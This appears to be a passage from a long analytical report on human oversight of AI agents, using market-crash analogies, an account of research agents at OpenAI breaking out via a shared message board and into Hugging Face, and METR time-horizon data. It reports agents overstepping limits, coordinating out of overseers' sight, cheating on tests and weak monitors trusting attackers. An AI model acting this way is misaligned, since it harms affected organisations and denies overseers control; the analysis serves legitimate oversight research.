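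At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, more buyers came in, and prices stabilised and began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. The pause worked because it gave other traders time to come back, even though nobody had switched off the program or could have found the cause in five seconds.

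The five-second pause did not fix a second shortage of buyers, this time in individual shares, that was developing at about the same time. People watching the market also had poor information. For more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late or more, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010), so the delay was at least as long as the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee concluded the pause had worked well that day but might be too short after a major news event. Within weeks, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of share trading, was working with exchanges on pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too far.

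On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its order router, the program that sends its orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a technician who installed new software on seven servers but missed the eighth. Old code on that server no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. That is more than 30,000 times the rate of the actions that Hugging Face recovered. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost over $460 million.

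Knight's staff could have found the fault before trading began. An internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, starting 89 minutes before the market opened. Nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up and knew almost at once that something was wrong. They spent most of the 45 minutes working out what it was while the router stayed connected. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which then began to make the same mistake as the eighth.

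An automatic limit would have acted much sooner. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the router within about a second, without anyone having to know about the eighth server.

Limits of this kind are harder to apply to AI agents. Every E-Mini trade goes through one exchange, and a computer can easily measure a price or a position in dollars. Agents act through many services, and no single number shows that an agent has exceeded its assignment. A company can still set crude limits, such as how many outside systems an agent may contact or how much data it may send out, and pause any agent that reaches one.

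### Ten weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The agents at OpenAI were far slower than Knight's router, and OpenAI had several chances to stop them before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's response time depends on which event counts as the start.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days until containment on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| First note on the message board | 12 May | 69 |
| A team sees the board and forbidden internet access | Late May | About 55 |
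| Security alert about the test | 27 June | 23 |
| Second alert, after an outage | 5 July | 15 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 |
| Alert that leads to the discovery | 19 July | 1 |

On 27 June, a tool detected unusual scanning of OpenAI's internal network and raised an alert. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the shared software service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

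On 5 July, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of the service. They blocked the route the agents had used, but testing resumed before managers understood the message board. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet by another route. The SEC criticised Knight for a similarly narrow repair. In 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million because a system had used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem without asking more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders.

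Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data had been affected. Its staff connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents only on 20 July, after they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI then contained the activity quickly, but shutting everything down took longer. It reported that all work with that family of research models had stopped by 23 July, then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

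For most of this period, the machines were slow enough for people to intervene. Staff had a serious warning two weeks before the break-in, investigated it, and let the test continue. Different people saw different pieces of the evidence, and nobody with the authority to stop the tests recognised what the pieces added up to. This is close to Wiener's point that an off switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it.

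Speed mattered more once the attack had begun. About eleven and a half hours passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's secrets and the first commands that agents ran on its servers. That was enough time for a team that responded within an hour to intervene, but not for one that waited until Monday. Faster agents leave people less time to correct an earlier mistake, even when the mistake had nothing to do with speed.

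OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitoring methods to detect this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June nobody did.

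A newer rule addresses that failure. After one of the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, but the new rule makes stopping the default. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. At the hypothetical rate of one action a minute, 700 agents would take 42,000 actions in that hour. OpenAI is therefore building a way to end tests automatically when staff do not respond, and its eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

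A rule that favours pausing wastes a lot of time if most alerts are false. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests a day, one of which is dangerous, and its monitor flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff then get about 100 false alarms for each real one, and spending 30 minutes on each false alarm takes 50 hours of work a day. They will be tempted to dismiss alerts after a glance, or to raise the alert threshold until the dangerous test no longer triggers it.

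### How much people can check

Many companies try to avoid the delay by having agents ask a person for approval before acting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this often provides much less oversight than it appears to. Agents produce plans, commands and results faster than a person can meaningfully review them. After a long series of requests, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

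Even a conscientious reviewer can receive more requests than they can check. Suppose ten agents each ask for approval 12 times an hour, and a proper check takes two minutes. The reviewer gets 120 requests an hour but can check only 30 of them, or 25%. With 20 agents, the share falls to 12.5%. The reviewer can either let the remaining requests wait, which removes much of the benefit of using agents, or approve them unchecked.

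People also judge an agent's work by signs that are easier to check than the work itself. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits are sensible with an honest colleague but much less safe with an agent that may cheat on tests, as many did on ImpossibleBench.

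Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people get worse at oversight the more they do it. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less its operators practise the skills they need when it fails. Later studies have linked heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. If the same happens to people who supervise agents, an approval system could become less effective while the agents it covers become more capable.

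Their paper is a position paper, not an experiment, and two of its three authors work at Hugging Face. Some of the evidence it reviews comes from chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation, and some is programmers' own descriptions of their work. It makes a good case that a record of approvals doesn't prove anybody checked. It doesn't measure how many dangerous actions people let through, or how quickly their skills fade.

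The law has not solved this problem either. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can monitor high-risk AI systems, interpret their output and override them. The duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems that companies intend to run largely without people.

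Mitchell and colleagues recommend designing systems to make people slow down at important points, rotating reviewers, and giving them regular practice in the underlying work. In the example above, having the agents ask for approval less often would probably help most. If each agent asked only three times an hour, one reviewer could check every request from all ten. But someone would then have to decide in advance which actions need approval, and an agent that finds unforeseen ways to reach its goal may use one that isn't on the list.

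### Machines that watch machines

The most natural reply to premise 3 is that overseers can use fast machines too, as Hugging Face did. It uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security signals, and it credits this with first detecting the attack. It then used AI agents to analyse the log of the attackers' actions.

A monitor can also review an action before it takes effect. In OpenAI's coding product, a second model can check actions that need extra permissions and either block them or ask the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record of the incident it tested. For actions that such a monitor covers, human response time no longer sets the number that get through. Instead,

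forbidden actions that get through = attempts × share the monitor misses

If agents attempt 1,000 forbidden actions and the monitor misses 10%, then 100 get through, however slowly people respond to the alerts.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, thinks this reply fell short when the Hugging Face investigation tested it. He points to METR's AI analysts, which gave lenient accounts of the attack. One played down a malicious change to Hugging Face's code partly because the attacking agent had approval "from the board", which was the agents' own message board.

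The attacking agent that took another agent's "GO" for authorisation had made the same error. The analysts ran on the same model as some of the attackers, and here they shared a weakness.

Shared weaknesses can make a monitor much less useful. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, and an attack needs five of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all five is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. But if it misses them because it has accepted the attackers' mistaken idea of what is allowed, then if it misses one it will probably miss all five, and the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. More copies of the same monitor would not help much. A monitor built on a different model might help, and so would simple rules that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as a fixed limit on outgoing data.

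Albergotti's conclusion still goes too far. METR's analysts had to work out why the agents acted as they did, and METR thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without them. A monitor can be useful just by noticing that an agent is using stolen credentials, which is easier than explaining why. The incident records suggest that monitors would have done this fairly well, but they do not show how well monitors would do against agents that knew about them and tried to hide.

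Better results in one place may not carry over to another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine, which lost money. The business later did much better at Anthropic's offices, with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive. But the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the Wall Street Journal's offices.

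*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal that AI agents should respond first when a company's software fails, and call a person only when they can't fix it. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but he worries that agents will one day meet a problem they can't handle, keep trying, and make it worse before any person gets involved. People would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done about it, perhaps while the agents were still working.

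This is a prediction, but the repair that made Knight's losses worse is a human example of the same thing. It suggests giving machines more freedom to pause a system than to repair it. The five-second halt in 2010 was safe to automate partly because it did so little. Pausing can also cause harm. A company can stop a test at any time, but if agents are helping to run a hospital or a power grid, something has to take over when they are paused.

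### What people can still undo

Response time matters most for actions that people cannot reverse. Overseers can prevent lasting harm if

response time < time until the action becomes irreversible

How quickly people must respond to prevent damage varies enormously between actions. At OpenAI, the agents replaced a trusted piece of software in an internal store with their own version. Nobody noticed for days, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other agent or machine ran it, so the delay did little damage. When agents copied private data from Hugging Face, even a response a minute later would have been too late to prevent the copying. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, but it could not undo the exposure of its files. Many actions are somewhere in between. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but getting rid of its unwanted positions cost it $460 million.

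Companies can often give overseers more time to catch an agent's mistakes. If an agent's deletions go to a bin that empties after 30 days, overseers have a month to notice a mistake. A payment system can hold large transfers overnight, and an email program can wait ten minutes before sending. These delays slow only the risky step, so agents can do the rest of their work at full speed. They also help overseers choose what to review, since a reviewer with time for 30 checks an hour should use them on actions that nobody can undo.

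Physical actions are usually slower than digital ones. An agent can order a thousand machine parts in a second, but the factory still needs weeks to make them, and the buyer can cancel in that time. Faster computing does little to speed up building work, shipping or the growth of cells in a laboratory. But slowness helps only if somebody is watching. Wiener's imaginary bottle factory ran at an ordinary speed and still ruined its owner, who didn't realize in time that he should stop production.

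Some physical actions are also fast. An agent that controls existing equipment may need only a single command to open a valve or cut off power, and the effects can begin at once. No response would be quick enough to prevent them, so a person or a monitor has to check such an action beforehand.

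## How far trends in capability can be projected

Checks that work on today's agents may fail on much more capable ones, so it matters how soon those arrive. Premise 4 is that capability will keep growing, and the best-known evidence for it is a chart METR first published in March 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have shared the chart constantly since then, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the work done by educated professionals.

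### Measuring agents in human working time

The chart shows each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that an agent running on the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The agent usually works several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it usually relies on experts' estimates. An agent then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

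chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the 50% horizon (the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that agents complete half the time) had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that trend continued for another two to four years, agents would be able to do a wide range of tasks that take people a week. In January 2026, METR added more long tasks and cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a later fit of 129 days.

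METR updated the chart again in November 2026, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is about eight times the 4.9 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model a year earlier, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

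### The projection and its weak point

If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months. The table starts from a horizon of 4 hours.

| Time from the start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 hours | 32 hours |
| 2 years | 43 hours | 256 hours |
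| 3 years | 141 hours | 2,048 hours |

After three years, one projection gives tasks of three and a half working weeks and the other a full working year. An error in the starting horizon, H0, matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true H0 is half the measured one, every milestone arrives one doubling time later than projected, but the delay doesn't grow.

The statistical uncertainty in METR's estimate of the doubling time is alone enough to make projections vary widely. The estimate is 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days, which implies growth of about 25-fold to 130-fold over two years.

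The formula also assumes that whatever caused past growth will continue. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists three causes. Developers increased the computing power used for their largest training runs about 4.5-fold each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements after the main training were worth roughly another factor of three. Spending on computers can't grow 4.5-fold every year indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. METR's November update showed no slowdown, but the prediction also covers 2027.

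METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. A curve that eventually levels off looks almost the same as an exponential in its early stages. METR doesn't fit one because the data show no slowdown, so tiny changes in the measurements would greatly change the predicted ceiling. The chart therefore doesn't show whether there is a ceiling, or where it might be.

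### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake during each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of finishing then falls by half with each further horizon length, as a radioactive substance decays:

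chance of success = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the 50% horizon. The longest task that the agent completes with probability p is therefore H × log2(1/p).

| Required chance of success | Task length as a multiple of H | Task length if H is 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0145 (about 1/70) | 3.5 minutes |
| 80% | 0.32 (about 1/3) | 77 minutes |
| 50% | 1 | 4 hours |
| 25% | 2 | 8 hours |
| 1% | 6.6 | 27 hours |

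Newer data don't fit this model well. It predicts a 50% horizon about three times as long as the 80% horizon, but Metavert's figures for six AI models from November 2025 to April 2026 give ratios between four and ten. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest ratio, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes.

Part of that gap comes from the curve METR fits. In March, METR (2026) explained that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the curve too shallow and pushes the two horizons apart. When METR tried other curves and corrected for noise in the human times, the ratio for Opus 4.6 fell to roughly four to six, which is still higher than Ord's model predicts.

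Another reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every task, and made six attempts at each, only about 3% of tasks would have ended in all successes or all failures. Ord's model may still describe how agents fail within a single kind of task, but length alone can't determine an agent's chance of success.

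The prediction about 99% reliability is untested. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Reliability and damage

People who delegate work need an agent that nearly always succeeds, but even an agent that nearly always fails can be a break-in risk, because many copies can try. In Ord's model, an agent has about a 3% chance of completing a task five times as long as its horizon. If a hundred copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%.

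The shallower curves in METR's data make this worse. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, METR's formula gives a 23% chance of success at four times the 50% horizon, while Ord's gives 6%. But METR has very few tasks of that length to check either figure. More attempts also wouldn't help with the kind of task that GPT-5 failed every time, and a failed break-in may alert somebody. However, when agents share their discoveries, as the agents at OpenAI did, a single success by one agent benefits all the others.

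An agent's best results are a poor guide to its reliability. As Metavert points out, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing twenty steps without an error. Occasional failures are a good reason not to trust an agent with a hospital's records, but they do little to protect against an agent that can try again. They are also a reason to doubt that a model that usually respects a restriction will always do so.

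### Too few long tasks

METR's older set of 228 tasks, used for most of the published horizons, contains only five that take people 16 hours or more. METR says measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours.

With so little data at the top, small decisions can change a result a great deal. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to a little over seven. METR also tried counting the model as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper.

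Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR found that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated, because a task is more likely to appear among the longest if the error in its measured length is upward.

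*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is reassuring because the projection is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could change the doubling time.

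Equal steps on the chart may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Metavert's figures, leading models crossed most of the easy range during 2024, so some of that year's rapid growth may have required little improvement in capability. This can't explain growth since then, which has been in the harder range. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. Without such units, nobody can say whether capability itself is growing exponentially.

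### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

Each of METR's original tasks is self-contained and has a clear criterion that a computer can check, while most real work depends on earlier conversations, other people and unwritten standards. METR found as early as 2025 that agents did worse on messier tasks.

The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that Naam calculated an 80% horizon on the companies' real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The chart-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. If horizons on real work also doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would put them about 20 months behind the chart-based estimates. Naam thinks the gap is widening, so the lag may be longer.

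According to Faisal, OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. The models' 80% horizon on real work grew between June and October, but Naam estimates that it grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

Tests that require judgement show a similar gap. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its staff could use, and the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task. Every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2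 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

These results are strong evidence against using the chart to predict when agents will replace office workers. They matter less for premise 4, because many dangerous tasks are easy to check. An agent trying to break into a computer system can usually tell whether it has got in, and developers can reward success at such tasks automatically. An attack on a real organisation is messier than an exercise, but an agent may still be much better at hacking than at deciding which research project is worth doing.

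### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. The group's timeline models gave substantial weight to curves on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before, for example 10% less. One argument for such a curve is that someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so beyond some length, tasks should stop getting much harder. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal objected that the forecasters had given little justification for this curve, which reaches infinity in a finite time.

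Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and the next doubling takes four months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time, the doubling times add up to

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/0.1 = 40 months

On the accelerating curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. With a constant doubling time, it would be about 41,000 hours by then, or 20 working years. The curves are much closer in the short run. The accelerating one reaches a working year (2,000 hours) after about 18 months, and the constant one after about 23. Several years of data may therefore not show which is right.

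The accelerating curve in AI 2027 failed an early test. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the curve required four hours by the end of the year, and doubted that any model would reach that. The commenter was right, since the best 80% horizon in Metavert's list for 2025 is 66 minutes. Even the early Mythos Preview, in April 2026, reached only 3.1 hours.

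Other measures have since moved the opposite way. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one company. That same month, Naam estimated that the time horizons in the original scenario were over 110 times as long as those in the companies' internal data. Both can be right, because an AI system can greatly speed up research by doing many short, checkable tasks while still failing most long ones.

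### Recent evidence on pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. It concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

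Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what it would take to double the pace of capability progress. Capability depends on both computing power and methods, so if computing power grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast as usual. Finding better methods takes both experiments and researchers' labour. If the two matter about equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. The calculation relies on a very simple economic model, and a different balance between labour and experiments would change the answer a lot.

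Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The blogger nostalgebraist offered a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and Anthropic may have gained the same one-off benefit a year later. On this view, progress would continue at the new pace without accelerating further.

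A separate sign of acceleration comes from *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

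This doesn't mean that capability is growing seven times as fast. The comparison starts from a very low rate, because OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Agents improved greatly in those years through training after pretraining, which the measure doesn't cover. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve, makes the same point about later training.

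gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that the sudden fall was mostly a backlog. OpenAI had struggled to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the new rate should not last. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out, since OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on. Broader indexes of capability show no matching break. In December, METR suggested that this might be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports, but it offered this only as a hypothesis.

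Together, these measures make it very unlikely that progress had stalled by late 2026. They are better evidence of a doubling of pace at one company than of self-reinforcing acceleration.

### How past forecasts turned out

METR's estimate for Anthropic surprised METR's own team. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected AI to speed up progress substantially, though he had.

Several forecasts of time horizons were also too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March, she considered this much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra is close to 40 hours, or about one working week. METR's 2025 projection was that agents would reach week-long tasks between March 2027 and March 2029,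 so they did so a few months early on checkable tasks, though they still can't do week-long tasks across a wide range of ordinary work.

Researchers had measured the length of tasks that models could do without writing out their reasoning, and their median forecast was that this horizon would pass seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that this model's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The missed forecast matters for oversight because monitors that read an agent's written reasoning can't see any of the work it does without writing.

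Forecasters have overestimated progress too, as the four-hour line in AI 2027 shows. Ryan Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it was a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. At the time, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

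The forecasts that proved too low are a good reason to distrust confident predictions that progress is about to stop. They are a weaker reason to raise every new forecast, because their errors were not independent. Many forecasters started from the same seven-month doubling time, so they all underestimated progress when growth sped up.

### What a horizon leaves open

A time horizon is an average over many tasks, so overseers can't use it to predict which means an agent will find. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The length of a task is also a poor guide to its danger. The agents at OpenAI got into Hugging Face after one of them found login credentials on the public internet, and a person who happened to look in the right place might have found them in minutes.

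The chart also can't show whether an agent will use what it finds, and an agent's willingness to cheat can make its capability impossible to measure. METR could not give GPT-5.6 Sol a reliable horizon because the model cheated on so many tasks. Metavert reports that METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it left those runs out, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The highest result is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

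In the earlier worked example, the danger depended on p, the chance of finding a forbidden route, and q, the chance of using it. A rising horizon suggests that p is rising, though not by how much. We can't infer q from it, because two agents that can both finish a week's work may differ a hundredfold in how often they use a route they know is forbidden.

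## Whether behaviour seen in tests predicts later and deployed agents

Developers usually test an agent before release to estimate how often it will use a forbidden route. For premise 5 to hold, the tests would have to predict much more, because it says that behaviour seen in today's agents carries over to later ones. Most critics of the argument attack this premise. People use a model's tests to infer how it will behave once deployed, and they use today's models to infer how their successors will behave.

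### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test runs without once going outside its instructions. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound, because an agent with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. For n clean runs,

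upper bound ≈ 3/n

The clean record is consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The agent may be far safer than that, but the developer would need about three million clean runs to show, with the same confidence, that it fails no more than once per million uses.

The runs also have to be varied. If the 3,000 runs were 100 attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the agent's behaviour depends mainly on the task, the developer has closer to 30 observations. An agent that misbehaves on nearly 10% of tasks could still complete 30 tasks without misbehaving.

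Even a large and varied test gives the wrong answer if real use is different. Suppose an agent breaks the rules only when a task is impossible, and then only 5% of the time. If every test task can be solved but 1% of customers' tasks are impossible, the agent would pass any number of tests and then break the rules about 500 times in a million uses. More tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in a failure rate that doesn't apply to real use.

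### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When a model passes a test, developers can learn more by measuring how close it came to failing. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a question it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a question produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They estimated it by asking the same question many times or, when they were looking for one particular answer, by calculating the model's probability of giving that answer.

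They found that the riskiest questions follow a regular pattern. If Q is the elicitation probability that only one question in n reaches or exceeds, then for large n

−log Q ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimated from the ten riskiest questions in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 100. The logarithm has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a probability of 1 in 10, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 3. A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would probably have seen no failures at all.

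Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the simpler one 72% of the time, and an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

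A second experiment was closer to the behaviour of agents. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions for imaginary assistants, in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power, keep it running or move important data elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest risk were off by five percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test made the bad option the likelier choice. In those cases the error was 14 points, not much better than the simpler method's 18.

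These forecasts cover up to a thousand times as many questions as the test, drawn from the same source. The method doesn't deal with new kinds of use, and Jones and colleagues warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in more open situations. Applying the method to agents would also take a lot of computation, because an agent that works for days produces no single answer whose probability anyone can calculate, and estimating a 1-in-10,000 chance by repetition takes tens of thousands of runs. The method also treats each run as separate, but OpenAI's agents in July copied each other.

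### Projecting a trend and projecting a mechanism

No one can sample answers from a model that doesn't exist yet, so forecasts about future models have to rest on other evidence, such as trends across earlier ones. There isn't much of a trend in unauthorised behaviour, since the rates rise between some generations of models and fall between others.

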